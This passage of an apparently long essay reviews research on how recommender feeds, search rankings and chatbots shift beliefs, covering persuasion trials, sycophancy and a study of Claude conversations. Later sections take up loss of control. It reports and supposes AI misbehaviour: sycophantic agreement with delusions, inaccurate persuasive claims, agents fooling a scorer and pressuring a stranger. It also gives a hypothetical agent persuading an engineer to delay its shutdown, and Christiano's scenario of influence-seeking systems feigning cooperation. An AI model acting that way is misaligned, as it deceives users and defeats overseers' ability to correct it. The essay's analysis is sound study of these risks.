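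Micah Carroll and colleagues tried to measure such changes and discourage them in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They trained recommenders on simulated users whose tastes changed in response to what they saw. An ordinary recommender scored 7.49 when judged by the tastes users ended up with but −0.08 when judged by the tastes they started with, so it had succeeded largely by changing what they wanted. When the researchers added a penalty for shifting preferences, the two scores became 5.28 and 6.21. The penalized recommender was less engaging, but it gave users more of what they had originally wanted.

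If a commercial feed worked like the unpenalized recommender, it would be another case of specification gaming, because it would raise its score by changing users' tastes, much as the boat raised its score by hitting targets. Both studies were simulations, so no real person's preferences changed. They show that a system could learn to manipulate its users without anyone intending it, but not that Facebook's or X's system has done so. A company could check its own system by comparing what users wanted before and after months of recommendations, but outsiders rarely have the data.

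### Facebook and Instagram without the algorithm

The largest experiment on real feeds took place during the 2020 American presidential election. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked on it with outside academics. Guess and colleagues published the results in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* Inquirer's *Facebook's algorithm not influencing beliefs, study finds* reports around 40,000 volunteers. They had answered invitations at the top of their feeds in August 2020 and agreed to complete up to five surveys, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual algorithmic feed.

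People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw about 15 percent more political content and 69 percent more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content. Yet the researchers found no significant effect on *affective polarization*, which is hostility towards people who support the other party, or on how far apart people were on the issues.

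Two related experiments had similar results. In one, researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, which drastically reduced the political news they saw. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* reports that this had no substantive effect on polarization. In the other, people saw fewer posts from like-minded sources, and their beliefs did not measurably change.

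These are good reasons to doubt that a few months of algorithmic ranking will transform an adult's politics, but weaker evidence that ranking is harmless. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook’s and Instagram’s Roles in the US 2020 Election?* concludes more narrowly that a chronological feed may not improve social media. Such a feed removes the good effects of ranking, such as demoting untrustworthy sources, along with the bad ones, and the two may cancel out.

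Critics also dispute whether the experiment tested Facebook's usual algorithm. Around the election, Meta temporarily changed the algorithm to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* that these emergency measures had reduced misinformation in the algorithmic feed during the study. Readers might therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm shields people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

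This criticism mainly affects the comparison of what people saw. The finding that the two groups' attitudes did not diverge still stands for those three months. But if Meta had made its algorithm tamer than usual, the experiment is weak evidence about the algorithm that ran before and after the election. Outside researchers will have this problem with any platform that can change its ranking during a study.

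### Moving hostile posts up and down

A later experiment did not need a platform's cooperation and targeted one kind of content instead of replacing the whole ranking. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension that rearranged people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

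An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method more fully. The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, and 1,256 people completed the study. Hostile posts made up about 11 percent of what participants normally saw. After three days with an unaltered feed, some participants spent a week with most hostile posts moved far down the feed, which reduced their exposure by 91 percent. Others received extra hostile posts, which raised their exposure by 23 percent. Each group had its own control group.

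Before and after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the other party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group afterwards, and people who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each change is as large as the long-term rise in hostility between American parties over three years or a little more. They found no significant difference in the effects between Democrats and Republicans.

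The comparison with three years makes the effect sound more certain than it is. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be almost nothing or about twice the estimate. The researchers ran the final survey the day after the week ended, and nobody knows how long the change lasted. Anger and sadness also rose and fell with the number of hostile posts while people were using X, but the researchers found no lasting effect on emotions in the final survey.

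Still, this is direct evidence that changing the ranking can alter how people feel about their opponents. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X. Their use of the platform did not change significantly either, so an owner could probably make a feed less hostile without losing much money. The owner could also make it more hostile, and most users might not notice.

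### Switching X's algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, when users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, the researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had previously used the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

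The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who stayed on the feed they already had.

| Share of people who | Switched algorithm on | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Republican policy priorities, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
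| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. A shortage of participants does not explain this, because the comparison for switching the algorithm off included about three times as many people as the one for switching it on. Neither switch had a significant effect on party loyalty or affective polarization.

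To find out why, Gauthier and colleagues compared the first 100 posts people would see in each feed. Posts from news organizations appeared 58 percent less often in the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists appeared 27 percent more often. The algorithm favoured conservative posts by about 20 percent and liberal ones by only 3 percent. People who had switched it on began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

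This helps explain why switching the algorithm off had so little effect. People who had used it for years already followed many of the accounts it had recommended, so they kept seeing those accounts' posts after it was off. The same process may also explain the Meta result, since nearly everyone in that experiment had been using an algorithmic feed before it began.

Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. They might care more about control over what they read, for instance, and react more strongly when they lose it. The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they can't rule this explanation out. The effect seems to come mostly from Republicans and independents,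 though the sample was too small to be sure.

The experiment measured how the algorithm's conservative tilt affected users, but not what caused it. An earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, when Twitter had other owners. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, which fits a system that promotes whatever gets a reaction. The tilt may therefore be an accident. But Musk had owned the platform for more than six months when the experiment began, so it may also be partly or wholly deliberate.

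### What comes first in a search

Search engines also rank results, but people usually use them with a question in mind, which may make the order matter more. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published the best-known experiments on this in 2015 and called the result the *search engine manipulation effect*. Epstein (2023) included their paper in testimony to the US Senate.

In the main American experiment, 2,100 people recruited online read about the candidates in a past Australian election, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, whom few of them knew much about. They said whom they would vote for, researched the candidates on an imitation search engine, and then chose again. The search engine gave every group the same pages in a different order. One group saw pages favouring Gillard first, another saw pages favouring Abbott first, and a control group saw a mixture. To disguise the bias, the researchers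 moved one page favouring the other candidate into third place.

Epstein and Robertson reported a "vote manipulation power" of 37.1 percent. This is the percentage increase in the number of people who preferred the candidate their search ranking promoted, not the share of voters who changed sides. Before the search, 701 of the 1,400 people in the two biased groups preferred that candidate, and afterwards 961 did. Supporters' share of the two groups therefore rose from 50 to 69 percent, or by 18.6 percentage points.

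One short search had a large effect on people's opinions. More than 90 percent of the people who saw biased rankings showed no awareness of the bias, and the few who noticed it moved slightly further towards the favoured candidate than those who did not. Epstein and Robertson suggest that people may trust search rankings so much that they take a one-sided list as a sign that the candidate really is better.

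The effect was much smaller in a real campaign. During India's 2014 election, Epstein and Robertson repeated the experiment with 2,150 undecided voters, who already knew the three main candidates well. The number of people supporting the favoured candidate rose by 10.6 percent. If each candidate started with about a third of the group, that is about 3.5 percentage points. A shift of that size across all undecided voters could decide a close election, but the researchers asked for preferences immediately after the search and didn't check how people voted.

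In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the American experiment with candidates from the 2015 British election. Across three experiments with 3,600 participants from 39 countries, they found a 39.0 percent increase in supporters, close to the original figure. A banner warning that the ranking was biased reduced the increase to 22.1 percent, and adding a label to each result showing which candidate it favoured reduced it to 13.8 percent. Only alternating the results between the candidates removed the effect.

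The effect extends beyond elections. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, tested people without strong opinions on the topic they were shown. The number favouring the promoted view rose by 25.0 percent on artificial intelligence, 30.9 percent on fracking, and 17.8 percent on whether people are born gay. In the AI experiment, this was an increase from 124 to 155 of 246 people, or 12.6 percentage points. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* reports a larger increase in supporters, 51.5 percent, from changing the order of YouTube videos about two Australian candidates.

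Epstein took part in all of the search experiments described so far, so work by other researchers is especially valuable. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) describes an experiment in which people received either the most or the least biased ordering of up to ten results. The degree of bias helped predict how far opinions moved, but only among people who clicked through to the articles. This suggests that ranking works mainly by determining what people read. Someone who opens the first three results in a one-sided list reads three arguments for the same side.

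The imitation search engines also made persuasion easier than it usually is. In the British version, for example, participants couldn't change the search terms and could read only the supplied pages. A real voter can search again with different words or ask a friend. The experiments show what a search engine might achieve by favouring a candidate, not that Google or any other real search engine does so.

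Epstein and Li reply that competition offers little protection. A candidate can answer a hostile advertisement with another advertisement, but by their figures one search engine handled about 92 percent of searches outside mainland China. Search results, like chatbot answers, leave no public record, so there is good reason to collect them independently during a campaign. None of this shows that the effect in real campaigns is larger than the Indian experiment found.

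### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured. A person who has never heard of Tony Abbott can change her mind about him in ten minutes without giving up anything she believes. Someone who has voted Republican for thirty years is unlikely to leave the party because of seven weeks on X, but she may change her view of a recent criminal investigation. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

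The results also depend on what the researchers changed. Piccardi and colleagues altered the amount of hostile content and found a change in hostility, while Guess and colleagues altered everything at once and found none. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on affective polarization, even when people switched X's algorithm on. These findings are compatible if X's own algorithm does not raise the share of hostile posts enough to measurably affect feelings. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues is evidence of what a platform's owner could do by reranking posts, while the other two studies are evidence of what ranking was doing at the time.

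A three-month experiment without the algorithm also doesn't measure how ten years of using Facebook with it affected people. Engadget's *New research shows how Meta's algorithms shaped users' 2020 election feeds* reports that the researchers said their results did not account for such cumulative effects. If people keep following accounts that an algorithm once recommended, turning it off is a poor way to measure its past influence. In a 2018 study, people's political polarization fell when they stopped using Facebook altogether, which fits this explanation because they also lost the accounts they followed.

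These experiments also cannot detect effects that reach everyone. Suppose a ranking system rewards insults, and politicians learn to insult one another to get attention. Newspapers then report the insults, and people who have never opened the app hear about them. If this makes everyone 5 degrees colder towards the other party, and seeing the posts directly adds 1 degree, an experiment that compares users with and without the algorithm will find only the 1 degree, because the other 5 are present in both groups.

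An effect like this could also go the other way, for example if public disgust at the insults made politicians behave better. To measure it, researchers would have to compare whole communities, as DellaVigna and Kaplan did with towns that had Fox News and towns that didn't. That is harder with a feed that a company introduces almost everywhere at once. The company could run a different ranking in some regions for a year and then compare politics across regions, though politicians and newspapers would still carry some of the effects across regional borders.

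## What chatbots do to belief and judgment

A ranking system orders what other people have written, whereas a chatbot writes the answer itself. Suppose a woman wants to know whether her city should charge drivers to enter the centre. A search engine gives her a list of pages, and even if supporters of the charge fill the top three places, she can see an opponent's headline further down. A chatbot gives her a single answer, and if it leaves out the opponents' best argument, nothing on the screen shows that the argument is missing.

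The answer also adapts to her. A language model continues a text that includes the chatbot owner's instructions, her question and the rest of the conversation. If she mentions that she runs a café, the next answer will probably discuss deliveries and customers. Asking for the case against the charge takes less effort than searching for it, but she has to think of asking.

Researchers measure this kind of influence as a *persuasion effect*, the difference in percentage points between the average opinion of people exposed to a message and that of a control group. If people who talked to a chatbot average 58 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the control group averages 50, the persuasion effect is 8 points.

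### How many people use chatbots for information

About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February. About a quarter of adults use chatbots every day, 42 percent use them to search for information, and 13 percent use them for news. Sixty percent read the AI summaries above search results, which give them composed answers without their opening a chatbot. ChatGPT reaches 44 percent of American adults and Grok 8 percent, so the same hidden change would reach over five times as many people through ChatGPT as through Grok.

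News is still a small part of chatbots' influence on belief. The University of Oxford reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 percent in a year, based on the Reuters Institute's latest survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* adds that it did not rise in Britain or the United States. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*, only 1 percent of respondents call chatbots their main source of news, and only 4 percent regularly click through to the original sources. Most people who get news from a chatbot therefore rarely see what it left out. A chatbot's answer to a question about a tax or a vaccine can also shape someone's politics, even if she doesn't think of it as news.

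### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest trials of chatbot persuasion took place in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion, talked to a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again. They could leave after two exchanges for the same pay, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges, or nine minutes.

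The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points. In the first trial, which used an earlier version, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later. These are large effects for a short conversation, but the participants were discussing single policies, and many people don't hold firm opinions on those.

Conversation seems to make chatbots more persuasive. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A trial with tens of thousands of participants is better at detecting a three-point difference, but because the findings conflict, the advantage of conversation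 is likely rather than settled.

The two teams agree more closely about tailoring. In the British trials, giving a model information about the person it was talking to added about 0.4 points, and no method of doing so added more than 1 point. This is a problem for the part of the information-infrastructure account that draws on Cambridge Analytica and Yeung's personalised nudges, which holds that influence comes from knowing the target.

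Facts, or at least claims that sound like them, made far more difference. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight instructions, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. The most successful, which told the model to provide facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The more checkable claims a model made, the more it tended to persuade people.

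Changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Across all the trials, the fact-checking system rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a system combining the most persuasive options would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that almost 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

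The falsehoods probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A plausible explanation for the falsehoods is that a model trying to supply 25 facts in nine minutes runs short of true ones.

A chatbot's owner can change its influence considerably without changing its name. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was about the same size as the August 2024 version but 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI had changed only how it trained the model after the initial stage, and it probably wasn't trying to make the model better at propaganda. The researchers estimate that using ten times as much computing power for the initial training would have made the model only 1.6 points more persuasive.

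Groups without the largest models can also build persuasive chatbots. The researchers built a program to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the replies of a small model that anyone can download. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching that of the older GPT-4o. A minor political group could do the same, but unlike OpenAI, it would still have to find people willing to talk to its chatbot.

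### Persuading voters in a presidential race

People are harder to persuade about a candidate they already know well. Before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). In a *Nature* commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that the conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Roughly a third of the effect remained a month later.

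David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", but it was about four times as large as that of video advertisements in earlier experiments, according to Polskie Radio. The chatbots were better at winning over opponents than at strengthening existing support, and they did better when they discussed policy instead of personality. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was more than 10 points. The search experiments also had smaller effects on voters who already knew the candidates.

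A 3-point shift on this scale does not mean that 3 percent of people changed their vote. Someone whose support for Trump rises from 20 to 23 will still vote for Harris. Only people near the middle are likely to switch, and their number varies from one election to the next.

The chatbots had instructions to stick to facts, and most of their claims were accurate. But across countries and models, those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. If two campaigns used the same chatbot in the same way, one side's voters could therefore receive less accurate information without anyone planning it.

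### Against debating champions

These trials compared chatbots with advertisements, written messages or no persuasion, but not with skilled human persuaders. AISI and the University of Oxford tested chatbots against such persuaders between October 2025 and May 2026. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, assigned thousands of people to exchange typed messages with either an AI system or a human, without telling them which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

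| Persuader | Preparation | Persuasion effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| The best from a tournament of 1,154 people | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Two more four-hour sessions, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
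| AI systems | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

During coaching, the debaters could see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement was too small to rule out chance. None of the 275 people in the first two rounds of the experiment did better than the AI average once the researchers allowed for luck.

The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, while the coached debaters made fewer than five. The AI's advantage therefore seems to have come largely from the number of claims it could make in the time available. But other things must matter too,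 since the slowed-down AI still made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters without persuading people any better. The experiment also barred the debaters from pasting in text, which a real campaigner would do routinely.

Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought it had lied or made things up. False claims were as closely associated as true ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot. This is relevant to the fifth premise of the information-infrastructure account, that correction is hard, because users can't reject false claims they don't recognise.

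In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, compared with 21.3 pence for the AI. However, the canvassers had to type, and £1 is a small amount to give away.

All of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their single conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect an effect from human persuaders, and they detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

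The researchers point out that AI persuasion could also help small charities compete with rich ones. But if rival campaigns all rely on the same few models, the companies supplying those models can favor one side by deciding which positions the models can be used to argue for, even if every campaign has equal access.

### Writing with a biased assistant

In all these trials, the AI was openly trying to persuade somebody, but a writing assistant can change its user's opinion while appearing only to save typing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text arguing either that it was good or that it was bad. Independent judges found that these people's posts leaned towards the assistant's view, and their answers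 in a survey afterwards did too.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation of how this happens. Someone writing alone searches her memory for ideas, but with an assistant she increasingly evaluates and expands on the ideas it presents. She still chooses which ideas to use, but she may never reach an argument she would have thought of on her own.

*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) reviews earlier experiments and reports that paragraph-length suggestions seem to influence opinions more than single words. In other experiments, people who wrote reviews with a positively or negatively biased assistant shifted their reviews in the same direction. Many people now ask a chatbot for the entire text, which goes further than the suggestions in most of these experiments. But Jakesch and colleagues measured attitudes straight after the writing, so their result doesn't show whether people kept their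 new opinions.

Assistants can also affect people who never use them. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that AI help systematically changes how readers see a writer and her views. A politician who reads a thousand letters from constituents might misjudge what they want, even if every letter came from a real person who approved the text.

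### Influence without a persuader

Chatbots can distort judgment even when nobody is trying to steer users toward a particular view. One way is through *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It can arise from a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model to produce answers that earn high ratings. People often rate agreement highly, so the model learns to agree. As with a feed that maximizes scrolling, the distortion is a side effect, since the company only wanted satisfied customers.

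*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people who had discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to take steps to repair it. This may be partly because the chatbot's answers mentioned the other person less often. Yet participants trusted the sycophantic version more, rated its answers higher and said they were more likely to use it again. A company that judges its chatbot by whether customers return could therefore make it more sycophantic without meaning to.

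Averages can hide this kind of influence. Suppose a chatbot tells 50 supporters and 50 opponents of a policy that they are right, and the supporters move 5 points further in favour while the opponents move 5 points further against. The average doesn't change, but the two groups are now 10 points further apart.

### What Claude users delegated

To find out how often such things happen outside experiments, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, to moral judgments that weren't their own, or to actions at odds with their values. An AI model read and classified the conversations so the researchers did not have to read users' messages.

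Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). In some of these, Claude answered "CONFIRMED" to users who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. Milder problems were more common. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

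The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and sometimes ended a relationship or confronted someone because of it. In another 0.018 percent, users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't fit their values. Some regretted sending messages Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

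Claude most often risked distorting users' view of reality by sycophantically agreeing with what they already believed, and rarely by making things up. Users mostly asked for this agreement. Other users relied on Claude for nearly everything, and one group of conversations included questions like "should I shower or eat first". A person who can't start the day without asking a chatbot has lost some control of her life, even though the chatbot has no plan to control her.

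In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval fell below average only when the harm was a kind that users tend to notice and regret.

Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the results. Only Anthropic had complete access to the conversations, so outsiders can't check the rates. The company deserves some credit for publishing unflattering findings. It also published the instructions it gave the classifier, which other companies could use on their own chatbots. But the classifier was a version of Claude. Its ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95 percent of cases, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since rating a mild case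 as moderate would count as agreement.

The study may understate or overstate the harm Claude does. It examined conversations one at a time, so it missed anyone who later regretted a decision and never told Claude. It also can't show that Claude made anyone worse off than a human adviser would have. A friend who hears one side of a quarrel often takes that side too. Sharma and colleagues found rising rates of potential harm between late 2024 and late 2025, but only in the rated conversations, and they don't know whether the rise came from changes in Claude, its users or rating habits.

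### From a laboratory to a country

A persuasion effect tells how far the participants moved, and most people in a country are not participants. Suppose a chatbot campaign moves the people it reaches by 5 points, reaches 10 percent of the population, and half the effect persists. The average opinion in the country then moves by

5 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.25 points.

With the same reach and the 1.9-point effect that AISI and Oxford still found after several months, the result is 0.19 points. Even these figures may be too high, because participants in the trials had agreed to take part and were paid. Few people would choose to argue about politics with a chatbot for 14 minutes unpaid, and those who did might already be unusually interested in politics. Outside the laboratory, a rival campaign might also cancel out the effect.

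A chatbot that people consult every day can influence them repeatedly, unlike a single campaign. Suppose its answers lean slightly one way and move its users by 1 point a month, and that 40 percent of any earlier shift remains a month later, roughly as in the first British trial. The total shift among users approaches 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …, or about 1.7 points. If the chatbot reaches 44 percent of adults, as ChatGPT does in the United States, the average across all adults moves by about 0.7 points. That lasting shift is almost three times as large as the single campaign's, although the monthly push is only a fifth as strong.

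This calculation relies on two assumptions that none of these trials tested. The first is that repeated small pushes add up, although people might get used to them instead. The second is that a slightly slanted answer to an ordinary question moves people by as much as 1 point. The trials measured deliberate persuasion, which is very different from explaining how to register for a tax credit. If the monthly push were 0.1 points, the national shift would be 0.07 points.

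If most chatbots left out the same argument by default, users would also lose some of the protection that rival sources give, because comparing two of them would not reveal the omission. This could happen without any company planning it, since chatbots trained on similar text and ratings might end up with similar gaps.

### The elections that AI did not decide

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that AI did not disrupt elections around the world in 2024, though many people had expected it to, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. Drawing on decades of research into the effects of media, they explain that how people come across information and decide whom to trust limits what any new message can do. Large amounts of easily produced propaganda therefore change little if people ignore it or distrust its source.

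The evidence from 2024 supports them. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. It also reports that Trump circulated a fake picture of the singer Taylor Swift endorsing him, which Swift corrected. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results.

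A defender of the information-infrastructure account can answer that fake calls and pictures were the wrong thing to look for. People receive these unasked, from sources they have reason to doubt, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate already trusts it to some extent. The 2024 elections are also weak evidence about today's chatbots, because fewer people used chatbots then. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that millions now use them to find information about elections. A shift of a quarter of a point would have been almost impossible to detect in 2024 among everything else that influences voters.

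The last part of this reply is true, but it also supports Simon and Altay, because an effect too small to detect is too small to bear out most of the predictions they criticise. Their point about attention also remains strong. Hackenburg and colleagues accept it, writing that the number of people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. The sceptics have good reason to doubt the influence of campaign chatbots, which must compete for attention, but less reason to doubt the influence of a slant in chatbots that people already consult every day.

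An AI company could test the effect of such a lean by giving randomly chosen users slightly different default answers for several months, then comparing their opinions. But doing this secretly during an election is what the company's critics fear. An open trial with volunteers would be more acceptable. A milder version could compare a chatbot's usual political answers with answers that always include the best opposing argument.

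## How the two dangers can feed each other

Suppose an AI agent is pursuing a goal its operators did not intend, and an engineer is about to switch it off. The agent writes her a convincing message arguing that the work needs another week, and she waits. The unintended goal is a danger of autonomous machines, and the message is a danger of systems that shape what people perceive, so it would make little sense to ask which is the main danger.

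The two dangers could feed each other in at least four ways. An autonomous system could use persuasion to get what it needs. Dependence on AI for information could make people worse at noticing and correcting failures. Owners of obedient AI systems could use them to seize power. Institutions that no longer need people could stop answering to them. Evidence supports some of these links, but others are still mostly conjecture.

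### Systems that need a person to say yes

Software often needs help from a person who holds the password, approves the code or pays the bill. Persuasion is on Carlsmith's list of ways to gain power, and in such cases it may be easier than hacking. The system doesn't have to convince most people, either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it writes to 1,000 people who could each give it access, and that each has a 0.5 percent chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one of them agrees is

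1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

But if 1 percent of the people who refuse also report the message, there will be about ten reports, and the attempt will succeed only if nobody acts on them in time.

Researchers have seen the parts of this link only separately. Agents in the British tests invented people to pressure a stranger, and models instructed to persuade have beaten champion debaters. But the pressure failed, and humans had chosen the models' goal in the debates. Changing someone's opinion on a policy is also much easier than getting an administrator to hand over a password. Nobody has publicly reported an AI system that persuaded people to give it lasting power, so that part is conjecture, though it isn't very far from what agents have already tried.

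### Christiano's whimper and bang

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) connects the two dangers more closely. It describes a failure in two parts, as an alternative to the usual picture of a malicious AI that surprises its makers.

The first part is about goals that are easy to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because there is no quick way to test whether the help worked. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. At first it would do this by preventing crime, but eventually it would hide its own failures and discourage complaints. In another example, advisers convince investors that their money is changing the world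 when it isn't.

People can fix such measures for a while, until this becomes too complicated to do without AI. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". There may be no moment when everyone agrees something has gone wrong, partly because people really are getting richer. This part is close to Forster's story, since no machine has rebelled and no owner has planned the deception.

The second part is about systems that seek influence and do well in training because that is how they gain it. They are hard to weed out, since developers who favour systems that seem harmless reward them for seeming harmless, whether or not they are. Other AI systems used to detect them may also seek influence. They all do useful work until a war, a disaster or a cyberattack causes many automated systems to fail together and people can no longer recover. The influence-seeking systems then have no more reason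 to cooperate. This is the "bang", although Christiano also imagines a quiet version in which military leaders give an order and nothing happens.

Systems that distort what people perceive can make autonomous machines more dangerous. People who no longer know how well their police, companies and governments are working are less likely to notice that some of the AI systems those institutions use are only pretending to cooperate.

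Christiano offers an argument rather than data, and he acknowledges that any precise picture of the catastrophe is very unlikely to be right. The agents that tried to fool a scorer in July 2026 fit his description of systems that pursue a measure instead of the goal it was meant to track. There is no comparable evidence for a whole economy that works this way, or for systems that wait years for a chance to act.

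Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, commented that the story could mislead people into thinking that no robot armies were involved, when systems like these might well end up controlling the armies. Another commenter worried that a vivid story about one risk would lead readers to remember it as the main or only risk.

### What people lose when they lose control

Researchers often discuss loss of control without saying what control is. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the outcome is not a foregone conclusion. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, even though it reliably does what people want. The definition also puts what people can do ahead of what they can make other things do, since a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still be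 hungry.

By this definition, control has four requirements:

1. People can set goals and change them.
2. They have a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening.
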